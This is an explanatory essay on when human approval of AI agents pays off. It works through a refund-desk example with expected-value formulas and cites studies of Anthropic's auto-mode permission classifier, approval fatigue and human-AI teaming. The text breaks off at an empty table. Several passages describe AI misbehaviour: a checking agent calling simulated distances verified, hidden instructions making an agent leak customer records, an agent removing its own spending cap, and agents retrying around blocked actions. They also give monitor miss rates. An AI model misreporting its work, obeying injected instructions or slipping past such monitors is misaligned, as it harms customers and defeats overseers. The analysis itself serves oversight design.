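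Flagging an error doesn't guarantee that anyone corrects it. In the 95 failed agent runs that Wang and colleagues examined, an agent, tool or checker flagged a problem in 31%. Some response followed in 34 runs, usually a retry or a new plan, but none completely removed the error. Typically the agent changed its next step but kept the false belief that had caused the problem. In one run, a checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. The sample leaves out successful runs, and no human checked the analysis, but it would still be unwise for the shop to send an alert back to the refund agent and assume that the second attempt will be right. The alert should stop the payment or go to the clerk.

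### Anthropic's permission classifier

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users by default before it ran a command or changed a file. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on several plans. In this mode, a model called a classifier decides whether to allow or block most of the actions that users previously had to approve.

Users had been approving 93% of prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands were presumably safe, so these rates alone don't show how many dangerous ones people let through. However, people who see many prompts tend to stop reading them closely.

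The classifier evaluates an action before it happens, which largely solves the problem of timing. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive explanation can't influence it. Some actions skip the classifier, including reading files and editing files inside the project, where the user can review and undo changes.

The monitor has a fast first stage that errs on the side of blocking and a slower second stage that reconsiders whatever the first flagged. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real actions from its employees' work and on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted.

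| | False alarms on ordinary actions | Misses among the 52 cases |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubles the misses. The first stage alone would wrongly block 850 of every 10,000 ordinary actions, compared with 40 for the full system. After a false alarm, the agent usually just tries another way to do the task.

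With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the test excluded harmful actions that nobody noticed. The miss rate could therefore be higher for errors that people find hard to see.

Anthropic also compared the classifier with people. It hired 1,053 testers through a research company and, during each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%) and did worse as the sessions went on. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

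The gap is far too large to be chance, and it is strong evidence against relying on a stream of approval prompts. It is weaker evidence about careful reviewers, because the testers worked in an environment set up for the study, where a mistake couldn't damage anything of their own. Anthropic was also evaluating its own product, and it gives no false-alarm rate for this comparison. The 0.4% comes from a different test, so it can't be combined with the 89% to describe one monitor.

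Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The shop could apply the experiment's design to its refund desk by slipping the same wrong refunds into the clerk's queue and the monitor's, then counting the errors each catches and the correct refunds each stops.

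## Measuring what the human adds

The clerk's approvals cost the shop $15,000 a month. To find out whether they are worth it, the shop has to compare that cost with the losses the clerk prevents, and count the good decisions the clerk wrongly overturns.

### When software should act, ask or do nothing

Software designers faced a similar choice long before AI agents existed. If a message mentions lunch on Thursday, an email assistant can make a calendar entry, ask the user first or do nothing. In 1999, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research proposed a rule for this choice in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* and tried it out in LookOut, an email assistant that helped schedule meetings.

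Horvitz compares the options by their expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Let q be the probability that the user wants the entry. The values below are invented and range from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

| Option | User wants the entry | User doesn't want it | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 | q |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
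| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1 | 1 − 0.6q |

With these values, the assistant should do nothing if q is below 33%, ask if it is between 33% and 80%, and act if it is above 80%. Asking scores less than 1 because it interrupts the user. If the interruption were more annoying and asking scored only 0.6, the assistant should never ask. It should act when q is above 62.5% and otherwise do nothing.

At the refund desk, the agent asks by sending a proposal to the clerk. LookOut's users know whether they want to have lunch on Thursday, but the clerk may not know whether a kettle cracked in transit, so the shop also has to allow for wrong answers from the clerk.

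### The value of one review

The marginal value of human review is the loss a reviewer prevents, minus the harm of the reviewer's own mistakes and the cost of the review. For a single case, the expected value is

p·d·L − (1 − p)·f·K − c

| Term | Meaning | Ordinary refund | Large refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | Agent's error rate | 2% | 5% |
| d | Share of those errors the clerk catches | 60% | 60% |
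| L | Loss prevented by catching one | $40 | $800 |
| f | Share of correct decisions the clerk wrongly overrides | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| K | Cost of a wrongful override, such as handling a complaint | $20 | $20 |
| c | Cost of the review | $1.50 | $1.50 |

For an ordinary refund, the review prevents an expected loss of $0.48, causes about $0.10 of harm and costs $1.50, so its value is −$1.12. For a large refund, it prevents $24.00 of expected losses with the same harm and cost, so its value is about $22.40. Over a month, the shop loses about $11,000 by reviewing ordinary refunds and gains about $4,500 by reviewing large ones.

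The shop would have to measure most of these numbers, and some will be wrong, but it can check how much that matters by finding the break-even points. Errors in ordinary refunds cost an average of $0.80 per refund (2% of $40), which is less than the cost of a review. Even a clerk who caught every error would not be worth paying for unless the agent's error rate rose above about 4%. If the clerk caught 60% of errors, the rate would have to rise above 6.6%. For large refunds, reviews are justified if the clerk catches at least 4% of the errors. The shop can therefore be fairly confident about both results without knowing exactly how good the clerk is.

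The values apply only to a particular stream of cases. The monitor described earlier raises about 170 alerts a month on ordinary refunds, and 43% of them are real errors. If the clerk reviews only those alerts, p rises from 2% to 43%, and each review is worth almost $9. L should include only losses that nothing else would have prevented. If software would have cancelled a duplicate payment overnight, the clerk saves the shop nothing by catching it first.

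### Do people and AI decide better together?

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They registered their analysis plan in advance and measured differences with Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the spread of individual results. A value around 0.5 is considered medium.

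People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) cites one case from the analysis in which people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Together they were 14 percentage points more accurate than people alone but four points less accurate than the AI alone.

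Those experiments mostly used older systems that sorted cases into categories. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that the overall loss disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated update of their work, found a similar advantage over people alone (g = 0.53, from 1,955 results) but again found a loss against the better of people or AI alone (0.35, 95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). The interval includes the earlier figure, so the update doesn't show that the loss has grown.

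Only 171 results in the update included the AI working alone. The rest came from studies that compared people with and without AI, so they can't show whether the human was needed.

Even the 171 don't quite answer the shop's question, because they compare the combination with the better of the two, which was sometimes the human. A negative average therefore doesn't mean that the AI alone would usually have done better. In the 2024 analysis, combinations tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the people, and better than either alone when the people were better than the AI. Combinations also did worse than the better of the two at making decisions, but better at creating content. The results in both analyses varied far more than chance would explain, so the averages are a poor guide to any one refund desk.

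### How a second opinion can make things worse

In *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, removing the person improves decisions only because people misjudge how much the AI's information overlaps with their own. The effect of the AI's advice is the value of the information it adds to what the person knows, minus a penalty for using the advice badly.

The penalty comes from counting shared evidence twice. For example, if a customer's photograph convinces both the agent and the clerk, the clerk may feel doubly sure even though there is only one photograph.

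The point at which the AI should decide alone depends on how much of its information the person already has. In the paper's main numerical example, the person's own information is as precise as what was known beforehand, where precision means one divided by the variance of the error. The model's formula then gives these thresholds:

| Share of the AI's information that the person already has | Precision the AI needs before it should decide alone |
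|---|---|
| 45% | 1.55 times the person's |
| 67% | 1.10 times the person's |
| 75% or more | Anything above the person's |

A clerk who sees only the same message and photograph as the agent is near the bottom of this table, while one who can phone the courier is nearer the top. The shop may therefore gain more by giving the clerk a different source of information than by asking them to examine the same one more carefully.

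Testing the human and the AI separately can also hide what they add to each other. In another of the paper's examples, a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one of them examines a patient and flags them, the patient has a 6.5% chance of being ill. If both flag the patient using independent evidence, the chance is 83%. Two weak suspicions of fraud could reinforce each other in the same way.

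The model is theoretical, uses no data from real reviewers, and ignores the cost of their time. It also assumes that people keep making the same mistake, but they may learn if they find out when they were wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the studies behind the 2024 result and found that most gave participants no such feedback. Human–AI combinations tended to do better in the studies that did, especially when the AI also explained its advice. They tended to do worse when the AI gave explanations but participants got no feedback. These findings are tentative, and the studies may have differed in other ways, but the shop could cheaply show the clerk each week which approved refunds had turned out to be wrong.

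### Catching errors with the answer on the screen

Automation bias directly affects the term d. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. They normally got about 80% right, but only between 20% and 45% when the suggestion was wrong. Experienced radiologists resisted the wrong suggestions better but were still affected.

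The lower figures are the catch rate for someone reviewing an AI's work. Suppose the shop gave its clerk old requests with no proposed decision, and the clerk judged 80% of them correctly. The shop could not conclude that d was 80%. To measure d, it has to test the clerk on wrong proposals, presented the way the agent presents them.

Better AI can make people less careful. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites another experiment, in which recruiters who had a higher-quality AI examined CVs less carefully and performed worse than recruiters who had a deliberately imperfect one. If the shop upgrades its agent, p should fall, but d may fall too. In that case, a value of d measured before the upgrade would overstate the value of the reviews.

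### Which cases reach the reviewer

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much human review different agents need to reach the same reliability. The agents examined patient records and answered questions such as whether someone had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent stated its confidence, and the system accepted answers above a certain level and passed the rest to a human.

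The researchers tested 16 systems on 750 cases. Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. For the human and agent together to reach 76% accuracy, a human had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. On 10,000 cases, GPT-5.4 would need 960 more reviews than Sonnet 5, although it would rank slightly higher on accuracy alone.

The difference comes from how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The reliability of the whole system is

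(share accepted × accuracy of accepted cases) + (share reviewed × success rate of reviews)

Suppose an agent is right 80% of the time, a person reviews the 30% of cases where its confidence is lowest, and the reviewed cases end with the right answer 90% of the time. If the agent's confidence doesn't predict its errors, the unreviewed cases are also 80% right, and overall accuracy is 83%, three percentage points higher than the agent alone. If sorting by confidence sends enough errors to review that the unreviewed cases are 90% right, overall accuracy is 90%, so the same reviewer adds ten points with the same number of reviews.

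Chatrath and colleagues assumed, rather than measured, the success rate of human reviews, so 39.2% and 29.6% are not evidence of how much real clinicians would add. They acknowledge that the cases an agent passes on may be unusually hard, which would lower the success rate. They recommend calculating the lowest success rate at which the system would still meet its target, so that an organisation can check whether its reviewers reach that rate.

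If a company tries many confidence thresholds and reports the best result, that result will be partly due to luck. To avoid this, Chatrath and colleagues choose the threshold on one set of cases and test it, unchanged, on another. The system passes only if the lower end of the confidence interval is above the target.

### What happens when attention runs out

The formula treats each review as independent, but reviewers become less attentive as approvals pile up, which is known as approval fatigue. In Anthropic's test, people refused about 17% of planted commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

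At those catch rates, reviewing a large refund would be worth about $5.20 early in the day and $0.40 later. A refund clerk may behave differently, but the shop has reason to worry about where large refunds fall in the queue. The clerk sees about 330 proposals a day, of which about seven are large, and might catch more errors in those seven if they no longer had to approve the others.

Turan (2026) models this effect in *Oversight Has a Capacity*. A simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a certain number of reviews. Each review after that lowers the catch rate by two percentage points until it reaches 20%. Turan applied the model to 125 actions by coding agents, 83 of which were risky enough to need a person's approval or a block.

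| Reviews before fatigue starts | Safest share of actions to review | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed if the person reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Reviewing everything was less safe in all three cases because routine actions used up the attention that dangerous ones needed. As Turan points out, this result depends on the assumption that reviewers tire, and no people took part. The high miss rates also reflect a deliberately difficult set of actions. The model supports limiting reviews, but the shop would have to find its clerk's limit by experiment.

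Reviews also take up time that other work needs. In the *Queue & AI* (2026) model, each minute spent checking an AI draft delays everything behind it, so reviewers let more drafts through unchecked when the queue grows. With the delay included, a review may therefore cost $1.50 on a quiet day and much more in the week after Christmas.

Experienced users of coding agents seem to approve fewer actions individually but interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run with all approvals switched off in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of the agent's turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones.

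Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each action to watching and stepping in. People interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. This suggests that people often contribute information, which they can't do with an approve button.

The figures have important limits, since Claude itself classified the reasons for interrupting, and the data can't show which interruptions were necessary or how many errors nobody noticed. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more comfortable with agents from the start. In a sample of use by Anthropic's other customers, people had some involvement in 87% of actions in the simplest tasks, but only 67% in highly complex ones. People are therefore less likely to be involved in the work that is hardest to check, perhaps because it has too many steps.

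### The objection that bad design makes people look useless

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi would object to using such evidence to remove people. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that current agents make good oversight almost impossible, so a reviewer's poor results may be due more to the system than to the person.

Their argument starts from the need for oversight during execution. Agents are useful because they can choose their own steps, but this means nobody can list and test every sequence of actions beforehand. So when an agent is about to take an action, someone has to judge whether it is appropriate.

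A reviewer has to know what the agent is trying to achieve, what it has already done and what the next step might cause. Current systems record this information in logs that grow faster than anyone can read them. These systems interrupt the reviewer's other work with approval requests, and usually show the agent's decision before the reviewer has formed a view. The reviewer is also the user, who is trying to finish their own task while checking that the agent acts safely.

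Mitchell and colleagues argue that these conditions weaken the abilities that oversight requires. A person who mostly clicks "approve" loses track of the situation and, over time, some of their skill, so they are least prepared when the agent needs help. Developers may make this worse if they train later models on the approvals of inattentive users, since the model would learn from a careless click that a bad action was acceptable.

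A company that sees only that its reviewers catch few errors may remove them and treat the problem as solved. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to give the reviewer's needs the same priority as the agent's capability. They call for interfaces that help people regain their understanding of the situation, with built-in pauses where judgement matters. They also want employers to train reviewers to recognise fatigue and to rotate them before their attention fails.

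They are right that d measures a person in a particular job, with a particular screen and workload. But their position paper doesn't test whether the full set of changes would raise catch rates enough. The evidence on individual changes is mixed. Feedback looks promising, but Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' new interface did not help people catch more wrong answers.

The objection also matters more for some decisions than for others. No improvement in design would justify reviewing every ordinary refund in the example, because even perfect reviews would cost more than they saved. Large refunds are worth reviewing even if the clerk does it badly. In another shop with the same agent and costs, but where a typical error costs $150, reviews break even at a catch rate of about 53%. If the clerk there catches 30% of errors, each review loses about $0.70. A better-designed desk that raised the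 rate to 70% would make each review worth about $0.50, so the shop could be wrong to remove the clerk because of the 30% rate.

Low-quality review can also go unnoticed. Reid and colleagues call the problem "oversight saturation" and warn that it can exist long before any failure reveals it. The shop therefore can't tell from a month without a visible failure which situation it is in.

### Testing the reviewer and the desk

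The shop can find out by planting errors. It takes 100 ordinary requests, gives each a wrong proposed decision and mixes them into the clerk's queue over a month. Software marks them so that no money leaves the shop if the clerk approves one. The planted errors raise the share of wrong proposals from 2% to about 3%, which is unlikely to make the clerk much more alert. If the clerk catches 30 of the 100, the true catch rate is probably between 22% and 40%.

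Large refunds are too rare for that, but the shop needs less precision for them because the break-even point is only 4%. If the clerk caught 8 of 20 planted errors, the true catch rate would almost certainly exceed 19%, well above the break-even point.

To measure f, a second person can check every refund on which the clerk overrode the agent. If f is 0.5% of correct ordinary decisions, there would be about 48 wrongful overrides a month. The clerk should know that the shop plants test cases, but not which cases they are. If the shop uses the results to punish people, they may reject anything doubtful, which would raise f.

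A low catch rate doesn't yet show whether the clerk or the desk is the problem. The pattern of misses can help.

| Pattern | Likely cause | Change to try |
|---|---|---|
| Catches errors early in the shift but misses them later | Fatigue | Fewer reviews, breaks or rotation |
| Catches them when judging first, but misses them after seeing the agent's proposal | Automation bias | Have the clerk record a decision before seeing the agent's |
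| Catches them only when given the warehouse or courier record | Missing information | Put the record next to the proposal |
| Misses them under all these conditions | The error may be undetectable by this kind of review | A different check, or no review |

The shop then makes one change at a time and plants similar errors again, ideally alternating weekly between the old and new arrangements. The comparison has to include the extra cost. If recording a decision first doubles the time for a large refund, the review costs another $1.50. Raising the catch rate by ten percentage points would prevent another $4.00 in losses, so the change would pay for itself.

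Reducing the number of reviews is probably the easiest change to test. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which having humans review only selected cases detected about 15% more problems than spreading their attention over all cases, at the same low rate of false alarms. The book's author has not measured how much reviewer time this saves or how many defects still go undetected.

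The timing of human reviews may matter as much as their number. In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues analysed, the typical error became visible only two-thirds of a run after it occurred. A person who reviews the agent's plan could stop such an error before later steps build on it. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests. People may not be finding more errors in plans, because plans may leave more room for disagreement, but the figures do show that the same users who approve nearly every permission request don't approve everything.

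At the refund desk, the equivalent would be for the clerk to review how the agent would handle a new type of claim, such as refunds for recalled kettles, before it decides hundreds of them. One correction could then prevent many wrong refunds, so L would be far more than $40.

### What the formula leaves out

Averages can hide which errors a reviewer catches. A clerk might catch most $40 typing errors but miss a rare fraud that costs thousands. Multiplying the average catch rate by the average loss would then overstate the clerk's value. The shop should calculate that value separately for each type of error where it can.

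The formula leaves out some of the clerk's work, such as explaining refusals. The shop could estimate part of the value of this work by comparing how many customers return after the clerk refuses them with how many return after the agent does. It can't put a monetary value on a right to a human decision this way, because the right holds even if the decision costs more than it saves.

Other ways of scoring agents leave out even more. *Avatar Intelligence* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proposes an index for personal agents that takes the net value an agent delivers and subtracts a penalty for the human oversight it needs. Preventing a bad outcome raises the delivered value, so the index does reflect successful oversight. But if two agents deliver the same value, the one whose user spent more time supervising always scores lower. That makes less sense when the user wanted to take part, or learned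 something that will help them judge the agent next time, than when the supervision was a chore.

The shop also learns from reviews. The clerk noticed the repeated photograph of a broken kettle while approving refunds, which was worth far more than the $40 saved on one claim. Reviews also provide the agent's error rate, p, which the calculation depends on. If the clerk stopped looking at ordinary refunds and p rose from 2% to 7%, reviewing them would become worthwhile again, but the shop might not find out. If the clerk reviewed 200 randomly chosen ordinary refunds a month, they would normally find two or three errors at the current rate and about eight at the higher one. By the formula, those 200 reviews lose the shop $224, a modest amount to pay for an estimate of the agent's error rate.

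## Combining the tests into a decision

The shop's test results for ordinary refunds are mixed. The agent gets 2% of them wrong, the monitor catches 37.5% of those errors, and the clerk's reviews cost more than they save. If the shop requires an error rate under 1% and a catch rate above 50%, the clerk has to keep reviewing these refunds. If the shop lets a good result on one test make up for a weaker one on another, it may be able to stop the reviews.

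### Whether each condition is necessary

Security testers often feed a program random or malformed input to see whether it crashes, a technique called fuzzing. Nobody can predict what an agent doing this will try or what it will break. Ghanem would still let it work without a human on an isolated copy of the program, because the tester can replace a crashed copy, and this reversibility makes up for the lack of predictability. If software wipes the copy every night whether or not anyone has noticed a problem, the tester doesn't need a live monitor either.

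This stops working once an effect reaches anything outside the copy. Wiping the copy doesn't recall an email or repair a live system, so Ghanem also wants someone to verify the isolation. It also doesn't work if someone has to notice the error first, as with the shop's 24-hour hold on refunds. In that case, a less predictable agent needs a better monitor.

Predictable work sometimes doesn't need a monitor. Suppose the agent also writes the 10,000 emails a month that tell customers the outcome, and tests show that one in 1,000 contains a mistake that leads to a $2 phone call. The mistakes cost $20 a month, so almost any monitor would cost more than it saved. But a new model version might start promising vouchers, so somebody should still read a few emails occasionally. Good test results are a poor substitute for a monitor if one error is very expensive, or if customers can profit from an error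 and trigger it again.

The hardest case is when a human reviewer adds little because nobody could judge the action. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes approving each action of an agent on a long task as "impossible by construction" and contrasts this with reviewing the agent's overall record. At the shop, an agent might score customers for fraud using hundreds of details of their browsing and propose banning one of them. A clerk who sees only the score can't tell whether it is right, and would probably miss nearly every planted error.

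That is a good reason to stop paying for the review, but the bans are just as risky without the clerk's signature. The shop could record the scores for a few months without acting on them and see how many flagged customers turn out to be honest. Until the shop has a check that works, the agent shouldn't ban anyone.

The only condition necessary in every case is that the human adds little. This is almost true by definition, because if a review prevents more harm than it adds in harm and expense, removing it leaves the organization worse off. Predictability and monitoring limit the loss from errors nobody stops, but a spending cap or an automatic undo can sometimes do that instead.

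Meeting all three conditions isn't always enough. The law may require a person, or someone may deserve a hearing before the decision. Some errors will also get through, and a person has to decide whether the resulting loss is acceptable. Ghanem leaves that judgment to a named owner, however autonomous the agent is.

### Fixed thresholds or a single sum

Fixed thresholds are easy to check and leave little room for argument, but a near miss counts the same as a complete failure. With the monitor in place, 1.25% of ordinary refunds would still contain an error when they reached the clerk. The value of reviewing an ordinary refund, calculated as before, falls from −$1.12 to −$1.30. For large refunds, it falls from $22.40 to $13.40 if the monitor catches the same share of errors. A shop that kept the clerk on ordinary refunds because the agent missed a 1% threshold would lose about $12,700 a month.

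The utility formula in *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* lets a strength offset a weakness:

U = V·S − Cₕ − Cₑ

V is the value of a successful task, S the success rate, Cₕ the cost of human involvement and Cₑ the cost of errors. The best level of human involvement, h*, is the one that gives the highest U. At the refund desk, S changes by less than two percentage points when the clerk joins in, so the comparison depends almost entirely on the two costs.

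| Expected cost per refund | Ordinary, monitor only | Ordinary, monitor and clerk | Large, monitor only | Large, monitor and clerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human involvement (Cₕ) | $0 | $1.50 | $0 | $1.50 |
| Errors (Cₑ) | $0.50 | $0.30 | $25.00 | $10.10 |
| Total | $0.50 | $1.80 | $25.00 | $11.60 |

The totals differ by the same $1.30 and $13.40. The table leaves out the time the clerk spends on the monitor's alerts, which is the same with or without the approvals.

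*A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* argues that, with current technology, the best balance still includes a lot of human participation. The formula doesn't imply this, and the paper doesn't estimate any of the formula's terms. For ordinary refunds, U is highest with no approvals. The paper includes reputational and societal costs in Cₑ, so the shop should count what a wrong refusal costs the customer, even though the shop's accounts would show the refusal as a saving.

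### When an error is rare and ruinous

The formula has a serious weakness because Cₑ is an average. Suppose a fraudster could hide instructions in a refund request that made the agent send the shop's customer records to a stranger, costing the shop $500,000. If this happened once in a million ordinary refunds, it would add $0.50 to the average cost of each. Everyday errors add the same amount, so the two problems count equally in the formula. But the shop can absorb 122 losses of $40 every month, while a single loss of $500,000 might close it. At 117,600 ordinary refunds a year, the chance of such a loss within a year is about 11%.

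The shop can't measure this risk well enough to use the formula either. If the clerk would stop 60% of these attacks, reviewing ordinary refunds is worthwhile when more than about one refund in 230,000 is a successful attack. By the rule of three, the shop would need 690,000 refunds without a successful attack, almost six years' worth, to be confident that the rate was lower.

It is better to make the loss impossible, or at least much smaller. The shop can give the agent access to one order at a time and use software to block messages to anyone but the customer who placed it. A sensible way to combine the two methods is therefore to set a fixed limit, enforced by software, on the worst loss the agent could cause, and then use the formula to decide whether a review is worth its cost within that limit.

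### When review is too slow or there is too much of it

Ghanem gives five circumstances that justify more autonomy:

- The action is reversible.
- Someone has measured how well an independent check works.
- The decision can't wait for a competent review.
- There are so many cases that reviewers would become rubber stamps.
- Delay would help an attacker.

A reversible action or a good check limits the harm an agent can do, while urgency and volume are only reasons a human can't help much. Ghanem doesn't say whether an action must pass all five tests, but if volume alone were enough, a lender could take on more applications than its staff can read and then use the backlog to justify removing the staff. He lets agents take urgent actions only within preset limits, which suggests a stricter reading.

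Ghanem hypothesizes that, for high-volume work within such limits, auditing a sample would catch more errors than approving every action. This would be wrong if reviewers kept catching the same share of errors as the volume rose.

The refund desk shows when he could be right. A monthly audit of 200 ordinary refunds would find only two or three of the 122 errors that escape the monitor. Even a tired clerk who had to approve every refund would probably catch more. The audit can do better only if many errors have the same cause. For example, if the agent misreads one courier's delivery dates, finding one such case in the audit could lead to a correction that prevents a hundred more.

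### The decision on refunds

The shop can now decide. The table uses the earlier split of ordinary refunds into returned goods and claims that rest on a photograph.

| | Returned goods | Photograph only | Large refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds per month | 4,900 | 4,900 | 200 |
| Errors left after the monitor | 0.05% | 2.45% | 3.1% |
| Value of one review | −$1.59 | −$1.01 | +$13.40 |
| Monthly cost of those errors | $98 | $4,802 | $5,000 |
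| Clerk approves? | No | No | Yes |

The clerk stops approving ordinary refunds to the original card but still approves large ones, which cuts the $5,000 to about $2,000. The clerk also still reads the monitor's alerts and handles disputes.

Ordinary errors still cost about $4,900 a month, nearly all of it from photograph claims. The operations director should accept in writing both this figure and the wrong decisions behind it, about 122 a month. There were about 78 a month when the clerk approved everything and there was no monitor. Some of the 122 will be wrong refusals. The director can accept a loss on the owners' behalf much more easily than on a customer's, so every refusal should explain how to reach the clerk.

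The decision is more convincing if errors in the estimates would not change it. The next table varies one input at a time and shows where the decision changes.

| Input | Estimate | Answer flips at |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary refunds: start reviewing** | | |
| Agent's error rate | 2% | 10.6% |
| Loss from one error | $40 | $213 |
| Cost of a review | $1.50 | $0.20, or 24 seconds of the clerk's time |
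| Clerk's catch rate | 60% | Never |
| **Large refunds: stop reviewing** | | |
| Agent's error rate | 5% | 0.5% |
| Monitor's catch rate | 37.5% | 93% |
| Clerk's catch rate | 60% | 6.4% |

The shop can also use the loss figure to set the line between ordinary and large refunds. If the agent is wrong in 2% of cases, refunds above about $213 should require the clerk's approval. At 5%, the line falls to about $85.

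The decision on photograph claims is the most likely to change, because fraudsters can deliberately push up the error rate. Reviewing these claims would pay for itself if the agent's error rate rose from 3.5% to 9.5%, which would take about 290 more successful frauds a month. Each customer is limited to one refund a year without a return, so one person couldn't manage that, but an organised group with hundreds of accounts might.

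### The case against building fully autonomous agents

Some researchers would object that nobody should build fully autonomous agents, however good the test results. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, define such agents as systems that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints. They consider 14 values, including privacy, safety and truthfulness, and conclude that the risks to people grow as users give up control. They find no clear benefit of full autonomy that justifies those risks, and prefer agents that leave people some control.

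In 1980, computers falsely reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared the warning systems and discovered the error. The incident is a powerful argument for human judgement before an irreversible and catastrophic action, but it has little relevance to a $40 payment that the shop can cancel until the next day.

The refund agent isn't fully autonomous under their definition, even without the clerk, because it can only issue a refund, refuse one or pass the case on. Their argument still applies to the safeguards around it. An agent that could write and run any code might remove its own spending cap or empty the payment queue early, and the shop's calculation would no longer hold.

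*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) defines a fully autonomous system differently, as one that can develop its own objectives and has no responsible human oversight. It gives twelve arguments for banning such systems, from existential risk to security flaws, and rejects the idea that the ban should expire once AI improves, because some of these arguments have no time limit. One argument is that the number of AI incidents reported in the press rose from under 100 to over 600 after February 2023. The figures don't show how much of that increase came from wider use of AI or from greater press interest, so they are weak evidence about autonomy.

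Adewumi and colleagues don't oppose autonomous AI in general, and they let each field decide what responsible oversight involves. A refund agent with a fixed goal, a monitor and a director who can stop it would probably satisfy them. However, they argue that keeping people in an oversight role is humane even where full automation would be profitable, because it gives workers time to learn new skills. This is a reason to keep employing and training the clerk, but the shop could do that without paying for 9,800 approvals that prevent few errors.

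Both proposals also rely on effective human control. Mitchell and colleagues themselves argued in 2026 that having an overseer doesn't make oversight reliable. If they are right, an agent with an inattentive overseer may be closer to full autonomy than its design suggests.

### Who has to prove what

Critics of mandatory human involvement would put the burden of proof on those who want to keep a human involved. Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, is puzzled that lawmakers insist most on a human in the loop where the stakes are highest, since she sees strong evidence that AI works well in fields such as health care and transport. Lobel (2024), on the University of Oxford's law blog, proposes rules requiring the use of AI where it consistently outperforms people.

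Consistent superiority is hard to establish for rare, costly decisions, as the shop's large refunds show. But Lobel is right that high stakes don't make a reviewer competent. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) call a related mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into it when they add a human to correct an algorithm's failings, which the human may not be able to do.

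The most developed proposal is in Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He examined 41 policies and found that they gave people oversight tasks that, according to most research, people can't perform reliably. He argues that such policies make flawed algorithms look safe and shift blame to front-line staff.

One of Green's examples is a 2016 ruling by Wisconsin's Supreme Court. The court allowed judges to consider a computer's estimate of a defendant's risk as long as they used their own discretion, and upheld a sentence because the judge would have imposed it anyway. Green replies that there is no reason to use the score if it changes no sentences, and that if it does change them, the judge's discretion doesn't remove the court's concerns about its accuracy and fairness.

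Green would presume that human oversight is ineffective until someone shows otherwise. A government agency would have to justify in writing both the algorithm and the human's role, and support this with experiments on how people use the algorithm. He suggests testing members of the public first, because they are easier to recruit, and then the professionals who would do the job. The public or an elected body would have to approve the plan before the agency could use the algorithm, and the agency would monitor the reviewers afterwards.

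*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists useful measures: how many errors people detect, how well they intervene, how much time and mental effort this takes, and whether they restore a safe state. An approval button is not evidence of any of these.

Green would rely mainly on the algorithm where a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, and he warns that too much human involvement could make decisions worse. Where a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, he would have people decide without it. In mixed cases, he would have people decide alone by default and use the algorithm only if tests show that it improves their decisions.

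The same burden of proof makes sense for a shop's refund software, though the shop doesn't need a public vote on it. Poor test results for either the agent or the clerk who checks it don't show that the other is reliable. If the shop had tested neither, it would have no evidence for letting the agent pay refunds alone or for relying on the clerk to catch its errors. Under Green's default, the clerk would then go back to deciding refunds without the agent.

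## Handing over in stages

The shop has decided that the clerk can stop approving ordinary refunds, but that decision rests on estimates. If the shop drops the approvals for all 9,800 refunds on the same day and an estimate is wrong, the mistake will affect every customer at once. The shop can instead hand over the work in stages and ask for evidence before each one.

| Stage | Who decides a refund | Evidence needed before the next stage |
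|---|---|---|
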